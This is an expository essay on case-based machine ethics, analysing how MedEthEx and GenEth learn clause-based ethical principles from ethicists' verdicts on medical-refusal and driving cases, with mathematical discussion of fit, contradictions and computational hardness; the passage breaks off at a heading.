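# Keeping Revised Ethical Principles Consistent with Every Previously Judged Case

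## Cases, verdicts and principles

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethical reasoning into computer systems. In one line of work, a program takes dilemmas that people have already judged, works out a general ethical principle that agrees with those judgments, and revises the principle when a new judgment contradicts it. Each revised principle must usually still give the right answer in every earlier case.

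MedEthEx, an early program of this kind, advises health care workers on one type of dilemma. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the dilemma in detail. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a professional recommended, and the professional must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. In one version, the patient has an infection that will probably kill him. He refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine.

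According to Anderson and colleagues, the right answer is to accept the patient's decision. He will probably die, but the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. They call a decision fully autonomous if the patient adequately understands the medical situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears. For verdicts like this one, they relied on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the project's own ethicist, whose views, they say, reflect a general consensus.

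### Duties that conflict

The religious refusal is hard because it involves several conflicting duties. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave the classic account of such conflicts. For Ross, a prima facie duty is one that would settle what a person ought to do if nothing else were morally significant. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. That person has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and another to relieve distress, and Ross thought it right to break the promise. The duty to the friend remains, though, so the promise-breaker should feel some compunction and make it up to the friend somehow.

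Ross's list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven duties: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. He thought not injuring people (non-maleficence) was a stricter duty than doing them good (beneficence). He also gave much weight to keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for comparing one duty with another, and he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception."

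Ross knew that readers would object to this, and replied that his rivals were no better off, since a utilitarian choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has only an opinion about which is the greater good. John Rawls was unpersuaded, and called a theory with several principles and no criteria for weighing them "half a conception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*). Anderson and colleagues object on more practical grounds that people who may rely on intuition can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty on their side is the weightiest one. A program also has no moral perception to rely on.

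They proposed keeping the plurality of duties and extracting the missing decision procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree. They concede that this works only to the extent that ethicists agree. For MedEthEx, they took their duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which lists four. The refusal dilemma involves three of them: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

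### From a dilemma to a list of numbers

An ethicist scores each available action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction, with 0 if the action neither satisfies nor violates the duty. Anderson and colleagues give the numbers specific meanings for the refusal dilemma. On nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, and −2 means it will probably cause severe, preventable harm. On beneficence, +2 means the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 means the other action would have done so. Respect for autonomy takes only three values. Trying again scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

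The religious refusal, which is the first of the program's training cases, then looks like this:

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The bottom row shows the duty differentials, which are the first action's score on each duty minus the second action's. The differential is −2 − 2 = −4 for each of the two medical duties and 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy. A duty favours trying again if its differential is negative and accepting if it is positive. The program then uses only the triple (−4, −4, 3).

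In the refusal dilemma, the harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the lost benefit also has three levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. But each duty's differential can in principle run from −4 to 4, so three duties give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible triples.

This compression loses information. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, a later and more general tool built on the same scheme, give the example of a driver who steers into a clear lane to get around an object. An automated system could take control of the car or leave the driver alone. The two actions score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, so both duties have a differential of 0 and only the driver's autonomy distinguishes the actions. Absolute levels are also lost, since a differential of 2 may separate a fully satisfied duty from one that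 is not involved, or an uninvolved duty from a seriously violated one. Anderson and Anderson accept this because they hold that ethics characterises actions solely by the degrees to which ethically relevant features are present or absent. That is a substantial moral assumption, and anyone who rejects it will think that the scheme treats some different cases as identical.

### Positive and negative cases

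A verdict is the judgment that one of the two actions is ethically preferable. Each verdict gives the program a positive and a negative example to learn from. The positive example puts the preferable action first, which for the religious refusal gives (−4, −4, 3). The negative example reverses the order, which flips every sign and gives (4, 4, −3). The program should learn a relation that holds for accepting the refusal over trying again in this situation, but not for the reverse.

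The negative case adds no moral information to the positive one, but the learner still needs it. Without negative cases, nothing would exclude a rule that ranks every action above every other, since that rule agrees with all the positive cases.

### What a principle is

A principle, in both programs, is a list of alternative clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for every duty differential, and the first action counts as preferable to the second if at least one clause has all its bounds met. In symbols, with Δ₁ to Δₙ for the differentials on n duties and v for the bounds, a principle with m clauses has the form

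(Δ₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δₙ ≥ v₁ₙ) or … or (Δ₁ ≥ vₘ₁ and … and Δₙ ≥ vₘₙ).

Anderson and colleagues preferred this form to a weighted sum of the duties because, they argue, fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. From four verdicts, MedEthEx learned these four clauses:

| Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Respect for autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 3 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 |
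| 1 | −4 | −2 |
| −4 | 3 | −2 |

No differential can fall below −4, so a bound of −4 excludes nothing. Under the top row, an action is therefore preferable whenever autonomy favours it by 3 or more, whatever the values for the other duties. The religious refusal meets that condition. Its reversal, (4, 4, −3), fails every row because its autonomy value of −3 is below the lowest autonomy bound. In ordinary language, Anderson and colleagues say, the whole principle is that a health care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

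The bounds are all lower bounds, so a clause that covers one triple also covers any triple that is at least as high on every duty. Once the program has learned to accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, it will also accept a fully autonomous refusal with less at stake.

The scores matter as much as the verdicts. If an ethicist regards the patient's religious objection as an irrational fear and therefore scores accepting at +1 on autonomy, the triple becomes (−4, −4, 2), which no clause covers. Its reversal, (4, 4, −2), satisfies the third row, so the same principle now recommends trying again. A dispute about this patient could therefore be entirely about the scores, without anyone questioning the principle.

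### The coverage constraint

The case base is the stored collection of cases and verdicts. The coverage constraint requires any principle, old or revised, to hold of every positive case in the case base and of no negative case. If the case base contains only the religious refusal, the principle must hold of (−4, −4, 3) and must not hold of (4, 4, −3). Each further verdict adds another such pair of requirements, and all the earlier pairs still apply. A fitting principle is one that satisfies them all.

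The literature splits the constraint into two properties with misleading names. A principle is "complete" if it covers all the positive cases and "consistent" if it covers no negative ones. The terms come from inductive logic programming, the machine learning method that both programs use to derive logical rules from examples. These technical properties are much weaker than the everyday ones, which Anderson and colleagues describe with the same two words earlier in the same article. In the everyday sense, a complete ethical theory tells us how to act in any dilemma we might face, and a consistent one never makes the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances.

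If the program had seen only the religious refusal and had learned only the clause that requires an autonomy differential of 3, its principle would be complete in the technical sense. But the principle would not determine an answer for a patient whose refusal is less than fully autonomous.

The gap in consistency is more surprising, and the clauses that MedEthEx learned contain an example. If two actions tie on beneficence and autonomy, and one does slightly better on nonmaleficence, the differentials are (1, 0, 0) in one order and (−1, 0, 0) in the other. Both triples satisfy the bounds −1, −3 and −1 in the second row, so the principle ranks each action above the other, which is a contradiction in the ordinary sense. This does not breach the coverage constraint, because no ethicist had judged such a pair. It also does not affect the refusal dilemma, where the two actions always differ on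 autonomy and the principle ranks them in only one order in each of the 18 cases. But Anderson and colleagues planned to try the same principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, where the contradiction could matter.

### Why anyone wants it

Keeping principles consistent with judged cases is appealing partly because of the old idea that like cases deserve like treatment. Anderson and Anderson state this idea strictly: if two cases have the same ethically relevant features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one and the comparable action wrong in the other. *ApplE* (2025), which proposes a structured vocabulary for modelling ethical decisions, objects that machine learning models sometimes give different moral answers in very similar cases. The coverage constraint guarantees the answer only for cases that match a judged case or are at least as high on every duty.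 For other cases, even close ones, the answer depends on where the bounds happen to fall.

The other attraction is that people can check the reasoning. Anderson and Anderson point out that one can identify the clause behind a recommendation, trace it to the judged cases that produced it, and cite those cases as the justification. This is most convincing for a case the ethicists have already settled. A clause can apply well beyond the case that prompted it, and Anderson and colleagues admit that some of this wider coverage is "somewhat speculative". The program treats it as correct until there is a contrary verdict.

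They also claim that the method descends from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between principles and particular judgments until the two agree. The paper they cite, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), predates his well-known 1971 version and comes remarkably close to the coverage constraint. It looks for principles that would reproduce the considered judgments of competent people "case by case". Such principles could fail only by being incomplete or inconsistent in the technical sense, that is, by yielding no judgment on a case or one that conflicts with the competent judges' own.

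Rawls also allowed judgments to be revised to fit principles. For example, people often blame others for traits those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. Many withdraw this judgment once they see that it conflicts with a rule against such blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* stresses that in the 1971 version even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". Under the coverage constraint, by contrast, only the principle can be revised.

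Some sets of verdicts may be impossible to fit with any list of clauses. Even when a principle fits, a program needs a way to find it after each new verdict, either by starting again from the whole case base or by changing the current principle as little as possible. The same verdicts might then lead to different principles depending on their order. If an early verdict was a mistake, it is unclear whether later cases will expose it or make it harder to undo.

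## When some principle can fit every past verdict

Whether any principle fits a case base depends on the verdicts and on the language used to write principles. For example, no weighted sum of the duties can fit the four verdicts that trained MedEthEx, but a list of clauses with lower bounds can.

### A test for lists of clauses

When principles are lists of clauses, one that fits every past verdict exists exactly when no negative case scores at least as high on every duty as some positive case.

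No principle can fit every past verdict if some negative case N is at least as high on every duty as some positive case P. A fitting principle would need a clause that covers P. Because clauses set only lower bounds, that clause would also cover N, which the principle must exclude.

Suppose no negative case matches or exceeds a positive case on every differential. Then a principle with one clause for each positive case, using that case's differentials as lower bounds, fits every verdict. Each positive case satisfies its own clause and, by assumption, no negative case satisfies any clause. This principle is also the most cautious one that fits, since every other fitting principle covers all the cases this one covers.

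Negative cases are positive cases with the signs flipped, so the test needs only the positive ones. If P and Q are positive cases, Q with its signs flipped is at least as high as P on every duty exactly when P + Q is zero or less on every duty. A fitting principle therefore exists unless two positive cases, or one case counted twice, add up to zero or less on every duty. This happens with a single case when the verdict favours an action that is no better than the alternative on any duty.

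The religious refusal has differentials of (−4, −4, 3) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Suppose ethicists later considered another fully autonomous refusal, with only some harm and some lost benefit at stake, and judged that the professional should try again. That verdict has differentials of (2, 2, −3). The two sum to (−2, −2, 0), which has no positive value, so no list of clauses fits both. If the risk of death did not justify challenging a fully autonomous refusal, a smaller risk cannot justify it either, at least as far as these three duties go.

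Legal theorists use nearly the same test. In the philosopher John Horty's "result model" of precedent, a past case settles a new one if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example of a set of precedents that fails this test. The defendant won one case even though it was stronger for the plaintiff than an earlier case the plaintiff had won. The two precedents then require opposite verdicts in a third dispute.

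### Four verdicts that no set of weights can fit

Besides the religious refusal, Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on three patients whose refusals were less than fully autonomous. One had a virus that would run its course and refused medication because of false rumours that it was unsafe. The doctor should accept this refusal, since the medication could only ease some symptoms and little is at stake. Another had incurable cancer and refused chemotherapy because he had convinced himself that he was cancer-free. The treatment would have given him a few more months, relatively free of pain. The third refused simple, safe surgery to remove a large facial growth that had damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thought the refusal came from depression. In the last two cases, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

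| Patient | Verdict | Differentials | Learned clause that covers the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | autonomy ≥ 3 |
| Virus | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | nonmaleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | nonmaleficence ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | beneficence ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2 |

All ten sums, six for pairs of different cases and four for cases counted twice, contain a positive number, so some list of clauses fits every verdict. The religious refusal and the cancer patient have the smallest margin, with a sum of (−2, −2, 1). The last column matches MedEthEx's four clauses to the verdicts, leaving out the bounds of −4.

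A weighted sum would instead multiply the three differentials by fixed weights a, b and c, and prefer the first action if the total is above zero. The verdicts then require:

- religious refusal: 3c > 4a + 4b
- virus: c > b
- cancer: a + b > c
- facial growth: 2b > c

The cancer verdict requires 4a + 4b > 4c. The religious refusal then requires 3c > 4c, so c is negative. The virus verdict puts b below c, so 2b is below 2c, which is below c because c is negative. But the facial growth verdict requires 2b to be above c, so no values of a, b and c fit all four verdicts.

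Another way to check this is to add twice the religious refusal, twice the virus, four times the cancer and once the facial growth, which gives (0, 0, 0). Any weights give (0, 0, 0) a total of zero, but if they gave each of the four cases a positive total, as required, this sum would have a positive total too.

The verdicts on the religious refusal and the cancer patient are enough to rule out any weights that a person would want, because together they make c negative, which would count respect for autonomy against an action. In the religious refusal, an autonomy lead of 3 outweighs medical leads of 4 and 4. Under fixed weights, a lead of 1.5 would then outweigh leads of 2 and 2, and so would a lead of 2 if c were positive. But in the verdict on the cancer patient, medical leads of 2 and 2 outweigh an autonomy lead of 2. The ethicists seem to treat full autonomy as close to decisive, while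 the scale gives it only one extra point.

The failure is therefore partly due to the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 5 instead of 2, the religious refusal would become (−4, −4, 6), and weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would fit all four verdicts. Anderson and colleagues are right that no weights fit their numbers, but this is weak evidence for their broader view that fixed weights cannot express how the duties interact.

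### Forced and free cases

The principles that fit every past verdict all imply the same verdict on some new cases and differ on others. The first kind of case is called forced, and the second is called free.

Every fitting principle must cover any case at least as high on every duty as a positive case, and none can cover a case at or below a negative case on every duty. A fitting principle may cover or exclude any other case. The cautious principle built from the positive cases excludes all of these remaining cases, while the boldest fitting principle, which covers everything except what lies at or below a negative case, includes them all.

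The case (2, 0, −2) is a patient whose refusal is less than fully autonomous and whose treatment would prevent some harm without improving quality of life. The differentials put trying again first. No verdict requires trying again, because the case is lower on beneficence than the cancer and facial growth cases and lower on autonomy than the other two. No verdict rules it out either, because the case is not at or below any negative case.

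MedEthEx still recommends trying again, because the clause it learned from the cancer patient places no condition on beneficence and so covers (2, 0, −2). If that clause also required beneficence to be at least 1, the principle would still fit all four verdicts but would give no answer for this patient. Adding another clause with the bounds (−2, 0, 2) would preserve the fit and change the recommendation to accepting the refusal. The program's recommendation is therefore a guess, since the four verdicts are consistent with either answer.

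The guess affects Anderson and colleagues' claim that the learned principle supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence matters more than beneficence. They say this because the principle challenges a less than fully autonomous refusal when any harm is at stake, but challenges it over lost benefit only when the loss is severe. The four verdicts do not show that harm matters more. They force 16 of the 18 possible cases and leave free only the two in which such a refusal risks harm but loses no benefit, which are the cases needed to compare a risk of harm with a loss of benefit. If one added verdicts to accept the refusal when there is only some harm and to try again when there is only severe harm, a principle that treats harm and lost benefit exactly alike could fit all six. The ethicists may well believe that harm matters more, but the evidence for that has to come from their judgments about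 further cases.

The law has free cases too. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) uses a special symbol to mark a dispute that a judge could decide for either side without contradicting precedent, so the judge may develop the law in either direction. MedEthEx makes such choices without telling the user, who sees the same kind of recommendation for a free case as for a forced one.

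### The set of all fitting principles

A program could avoid this by keeping track of every fitting principle instead of choosing one. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a general method for doing so. A version space is the set of all rules, within a chosen language, that fit the positive and negative examples so far. Each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Because the program doesn't choose a single rule, it never has to undo a choice. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

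The set of fitting principles can be enormous. Mitchell later proposed storing only the most specific and the most general ones, as Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004) recount in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*. For lists of lower bounds, there is just one of each. The cautious principle is the most specific, and the boldest is the most general. Any list of clauses that covers everything the cautious principle covers, and nothing that the boldest leaves out, also fits.

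Often a program doesn't need even the edges of a version space. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (1997), the same three researchers showed that it can answer most questions about the space from the examples alone, provided it can quickly tell whether any rule fits a given set of examples. For a dilemma in which each action does better on some duty, the program can add the new case to the case base with one verdict, check whether any principle fits, and repeat with the opposite verdict. If only one verdict passes, the case is forced. If both pass, it is free, and the program could say so or ask an ethicist.

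Another advantage of the cautious principle is that it never ranks each of two actions above the other. Suppose it covered both a triple D and its reversal, −D. Then D would be at least as high on every duty as some positive case P, and −D at least as high on every duty as some positive case Q. Since D and −D add to zero, P + Q would be zero or less on every duty, which the test rules out. So the contradiction in MedEthEx's principle over pairs such as (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) comes from the program's generalising and was not made unavoidable by the ethicists' verdicts.

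### When fitting is too easy

A language can also be so rich that fitting the verdicts means very little. If clauses could set upper bounds as well as lower ones, a clause could pick out one exact triple. A principle that just listed the judged cases would then fit any case base without opposite verdicts on the same triple, but it would not settle any triple that no ethicist had judged. The program could not even infer from the religious refusal that it should accept a fully autonomous refusal with less at stake.

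The tradeoff with a richer language is that more principles fit the past verdicts, so there are fewer cases on which they all agree. The forced cases in the lower-bound language come from the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action. This seems reasonable for the duties in MedEthEx, but it is a moral assumption that the verdicts do not establish.

The language for describing cases can also be expanded. Anderson and Anderson designed GenEth so that, when two cases described as ethically identical have opposite verdicts, the ethicist must find a difference between them, either a new ethically relevant feature or a finer distinction in the degree of an existing one. Looking for such a difference is often the right response. In the invented conflict above, between the verdict (2, 2, −3) and the religious refusal, perhaps the second patient was coming back the next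 day anyway and would not have minded being asked again. Adding a duty on which trying again scores higher for that patient would make the two verdicts compatible.

Adding new features and duties can always make some principle fit every past verdict. If each case gets its own duty, on which the preferable action scores 1 and the alternative 0, and both actions score 0 in all other cases, then the sum of any two positive cases has a positive entry. Any collection of verdicts therefore passes, however arbitrary. The only protection is the ethicist's refusal to call something ethically relevant when it is not. A fit that required many new features is therefore poor evidence that the original verdicts were coherent.

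The usual remedy is to prefer the shortest principle that fits every verdict. The statistical reason is that there are few short principles, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many verdicts by luck. Suppose cases arrive at random and a principle is wrong about 10% of them. The chance that it agrees with 100 verdicts is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With only 1,000 principles to choose from, the chance that any principle this bad fits all 100 verdicts is below 3%. If there are a million principles, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

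This argument does not apply neatly to ethics. Ethicists choose training cases because they are instructive, not at random, and four verdicts would be far too few even in a random sample.

MedEthEx's principle also doesn't compress its verdicts much. It has four clauses for four verdicts, and it could not have fewer. For example, a clause covering both the cancer and the facial growth cases would need bounds no higher than (0, 2, −2), so it would also cover the reversed virus case, which has exactly those values and must not be covered. No other pair of cases can share a clause either, for similar reasons.

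The principle is also short in that only eight of its bounds exclude anything, compared with ten in the cautious principle. Eight is the minimum, and any fitting principle with eight must recommend trying again in the (2, 0, −2) case, because adding a condition on beneficence to the cancer clause would take it above eight. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would fit, and that their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible. The recommended treatment in this case therefore depends on a preference for brevity, and it is hard to see why it should.

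### The difficulty of finding a short principle

Checking that some list of clauses fits is fast. A thousand verdicts require only 500,500 sums. Finding a short list is another matter.

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, studied rules made of alternative clauses over yes-or-no features. They proved that, for any fixed limit of two or more clauses, it is NP-hard to decide whether a rule within that limit can fit a set of labelled examples. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a wide range of notoriously difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. The result holds even if an ideal rule only requires features to be present, which amounts to a lower bound of 1 on each required feature.

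The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to colour some objects with k colours so that no forbidden group has only one colour. Each object becomes a positive example, and each forbidden group becomes a negative one. The examples are constructed so that a single clause can cover several objects only if they could all share a colour. A rule with k clauses therefore exists exactly when the objects can be coloured with k colours.

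Pitt and Valiant's negative examples can be anything, while in a case base of verdicts each negative case is a positive one reversed. The learner's problem remains hard under this restriction. Any graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them, can be turned into a case base with one duty per point plus one extra duty. Each point gets a verdict with 0 on its own duty, 1 on every other point's duty and −1 on the extra duty. Each line gets a verdict with 0 on the duties of its two ends, −1 on those of all other points and 1 on the extra duty. Each line's verdict needs a clause to itself, and points can share a clause only if no line joins them. The smallest number of clauses is therefore the number of lines plus the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. Finding that number of colours is NP-hard, so finding the shortest list of clauses is too.

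Allowing a somewhat longer rule may not help either. Pitt and Valiant showed that even when a ten-clause rule would do, no fast learner can reliably find one with 17 or fewer clauses, unless fast randomised methods exist for all the problems in the class NP. The same concepts can be learned quickly if the learner instead writes a list of requirements, each satisfied by meeting any one of at most ten conditions. The resulting rule may be much longer, though, which is a drawback if people are supposed to read it.

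Relaxing the coverage constraint to allow a few wrong answers can add to the computation needed to find a principle. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) studies decision trees, which classify examples through short sequences of questions, and lets them misclassify some examples. The search is manageable if the tree is small, few errors are permitted, and examples with different labels differ in only a few features. Without the limit on errors, the problem is computationally hard even when the tree is small and such examples differ in only a few features.

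In some languages for expressing principles, it is hard even to find out whether any principle fits. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) studies rules for groups of interacting agents, such as vehicles in traffic. Its data are traces, which are records of the system's successive states. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the system met its objective. A conditional norm has a trigger, something agents must or must not do, and a deadline. It fits if every bad trace violates it and no good trace does. In one example, heavy goods vehicles sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. A norm that fits the records forbids them from exceeding 15 mph from when they enter that stretch until they leave it.

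Some records are impossible to fit. If a good trace passes through three states in order, and a bad trace is the same except that the first state occurs twice, no set of these norms can permit the good trace and forbid the bad one. The good trace violates every norm that the bad one violates.

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single prohibition can fit a set of traces is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is easy to check. They prove the same for a single obligation, for a set of norms of limited size, and for changing an existing norm as little as possible. In the proof for prohibitions, they encode a logic puzzle in the traces. Each variable gets two states, one for "true" and one for "false", and choosing the deadline amounts to choosing between them. Each condition of the puzzle becomes a good trace in which the trigger comes first, then three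 of these states, then the prohibited state. That trace complies with the norm only if one of the three states is a deadline, and therefore only if the chosen values satisfy the condition.

They also show that if any set of norms fits, then some set with no more norms than there are bad traces also fits, since each bad trace needs only one norm to exclude it. The cautious principle similarly has one clause per verdict, but those clauses can be copied straight from the verdicts, while finding a norm that excludes a given bad trace may take a search.

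These results concern the worst case. A program can instantly check every possibility for four verdicts and three duties, but larger systems usually rely on shortcuts. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one called IRON, which creates norms while the agents are running. It merges specific norms into a general one only when it has enough evidence, and splits the general norm again if that norm performs badly. In experiments, IRON produced more compact and more stable sets of norms than an earlier method, BASE.

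## Relearning the principle after each new case

GenEth builds a principle as a list of clauses, adding one at a time and stopping as soon as the list fits the cases, without searching for the shortest principle. When a new verdict arrives, GenEth discards the current principle and builds another from the whole case base. The coverage constraint therefore holds after every revision, as long as some principle can fit all the cases.

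Anderson and Anderson's program starts with a single clause whose bounds are all at their lowest possible values, so it covers every case, positive and negative. The program raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative cases. If the clause then misses any positive cases, the program adds another clause with the lowest possible bounds and raises them until the new clause covers no negative cases but still covers at least one of the missed positive cases. It repeats this until the clauses together cover every positive case.

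The program raises bounds only as far as necessary, which keeps the clauses broad. Anderson and Anderson do not specify which bounds it raises first. The order can matter because raising either of two bounds may be enough to exclude the negative cases.

### Six verdicts about driving

The worked example is a car whose automated system can take control from the driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each number below is a differential, the preferable action's value for a duty minus the other action's value.

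| Case | Situation | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to get around an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
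| 4 | The driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | A person is in front of the car, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

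Case 1 involves only the first three duties. Its positive case is (0, 0, 2) and its negative case is (0, 0, −2). Differentials can run from −2 to 2 at this stage, and the program begins with the lower bounds (−2, −2, −2). Raising the autonomy bound by one step excludes the negative case. Under the resulting principle, (−2, −2, −1), an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

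Case 2 adds the negative case (0, −2, 2). Starting again from (−2, −2, −2), the program raises the lane and autonomy bounds to −1, which excludes both negative cases but also the new positive case, (0, 2, −2). So it adds a second clause and raises that clause's lane bound to 1. The principle is now (−2, −1, −1) or (−2, 1, −2).

The later cases bring in the other duties and wider scales, and earlier cases score 0 on any duty added after them. The printed principles, leaving out bounds that exclude nothing, are:

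| Verdicts used | An action is preferable if |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Cases 1–2 | lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1; or lane ≥ 1 |
| Cases 1–3 | (unchanged) |
| Cases 1–4 | lane ≥ 1; or lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3; or collision ≥ 1 |
| Cases 1–6 | lane ≥ 1; or collision ≥ 1; or harm ≥ 1; or speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1; or lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1 |

Anderson and Anderson summarise the final principle in ordinary language. They say that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that the system should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

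The intermediate principles correctly predicted only one of the five later verdicts. The principle from case 1 would have left the weaving driver of case 2 in control. The principle from the first two cases got case 3 right and case 4 backwards. The principle from the first four got both remaining cases backwards, including the one with a person in front of the car, because a harm differential of −2 still satisfies the bound of −3. An ethicist teaching a program will tend to pick cases it gets wrong, so this record probably makes GenEth look worse than a random sample of cases would. Even so, it shows that fitting past verdicts is weak evidence that a principle will predict the next one.

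### Changes that no verdict requires

Relearning preserves the program's answer in every judged case and in every forced case, where all the principles that fit the verdicts agree. New verdicts can rule out some of these principles but can't add any, so those that remain will still agree, assuming the duties and scores stay the same. In free cases, where the fitting principles disagree, the program's answer can change at any revision.

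Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid an empty crate. The system could take control and hold the car in its lane, but the car would then hit the crate. Nobody would be hurt either way. Leaving the driver in control scores 1 on collision, −1 on lane and 1 on autonomy, and taking control scores the opposite on each. The differentials for leaving the driver in control are (2, −2, 2). Once duties for speed and harm are added, their differentials in this case are zero.

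| Verdicts used | Answer about the crate |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | Leave the driver in control |
| Cases 1–2 or 1–3 | Take control and hit the crate |
| Cases 1–4 or 1–6 | Each action is preferable to the other |

No ethicist ever judged a case like this, so the judged cases never constrain its verdict. The first change happens because the program had to cover the case of the weaving driver. It learned from that case that a lane differential of 1 or more makes an action preferable, regardless of the other duties.

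GenEth could have fitted both verdicts without changing its answer about the crate. Under one such principle, an action is preferable if lane and autonomy are both at least −1, if collision is at least 1 and autonomy at least −1, or if lane is at least 1 and collision at least −1. This principle is longer than the one GenEth learned, but it still recommends leaving the driver in control in the crate case.

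Some of this instability is just learning. The weaving case is evidence that staying in lane can outweigh autonomy, and a program should revise its answers about that conflict. But the two actions in the weaving case score the same on collision, so the verdict is not evidence about whether staying in lane is worth a collision. Anderson and Anderson call the program's answers in untested cases "provisional determinations", which warns users that the answers may change. It would be more useful if the program also reported which answers had changed and whether any verdict required the change.

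### Two actions, each preferable to the other

The last row of the crate table is a contradiction because leaving the driver in control meets the clause "collision ≥ 1" and taking control meets the clause "lane ≥ 1". The same contradiction arises when autonomy is not at issue. If the system is already driving and must either swerve out of its lane or hit the crate, the differentials for swerving are (2, −2, 0, 0, 0). The collision clause then makes swerving preferable, while the lane clause makes staying in the lane preferable.

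The contradictions in MedEthEx's principle did not affect the refusal dilemma it was trained on, but GenEth's do affect the driving dilemma. In all six driving cases, the two actions differ by 2 on autonomy. With that difference fixed, the other four duties have 9, 5, 9 and 9 possible differences on the scales the six cases need, which makes 3,645 possible cases. The six verdicts determine the answer in 760 of these (about 21%). The final principle gives a single answer in 1,070 cases and contradicts itself in the other 2,575 (about 71%), ranking each action above the other. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, so 71% is not an error rate, but the contradictions are clearly not confined to rare cases.

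As with MedEthEx, the verdicts do not cause the contradictions. The cautious principle would avoid every contradiction by giving no answer in the 2,885 free cases, but GenEth favours broad clauses. Anderson and Anderson count breadth as a merit, and one of their objections to decision trees is that a rule extracted from one covers fewer untested examples. Breadth is a strange thing to maximise for a preference between two actions, though, because the principle should cover at most one of the two orders. A principle that covers more than half of all possible ordered pairs must therefore contradict itself somewhere.

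The collision clause is unnecessary. The program added it for the bale of hay, but the harm clause in the final principle also covers that case. Without the collision clause, the other four still fit all six verdicts, and the contradiction about swerving disappears. Unfortunately, the shorter principle then recommends staying in lane and hitting the crate.

### Why the program needs an ordering

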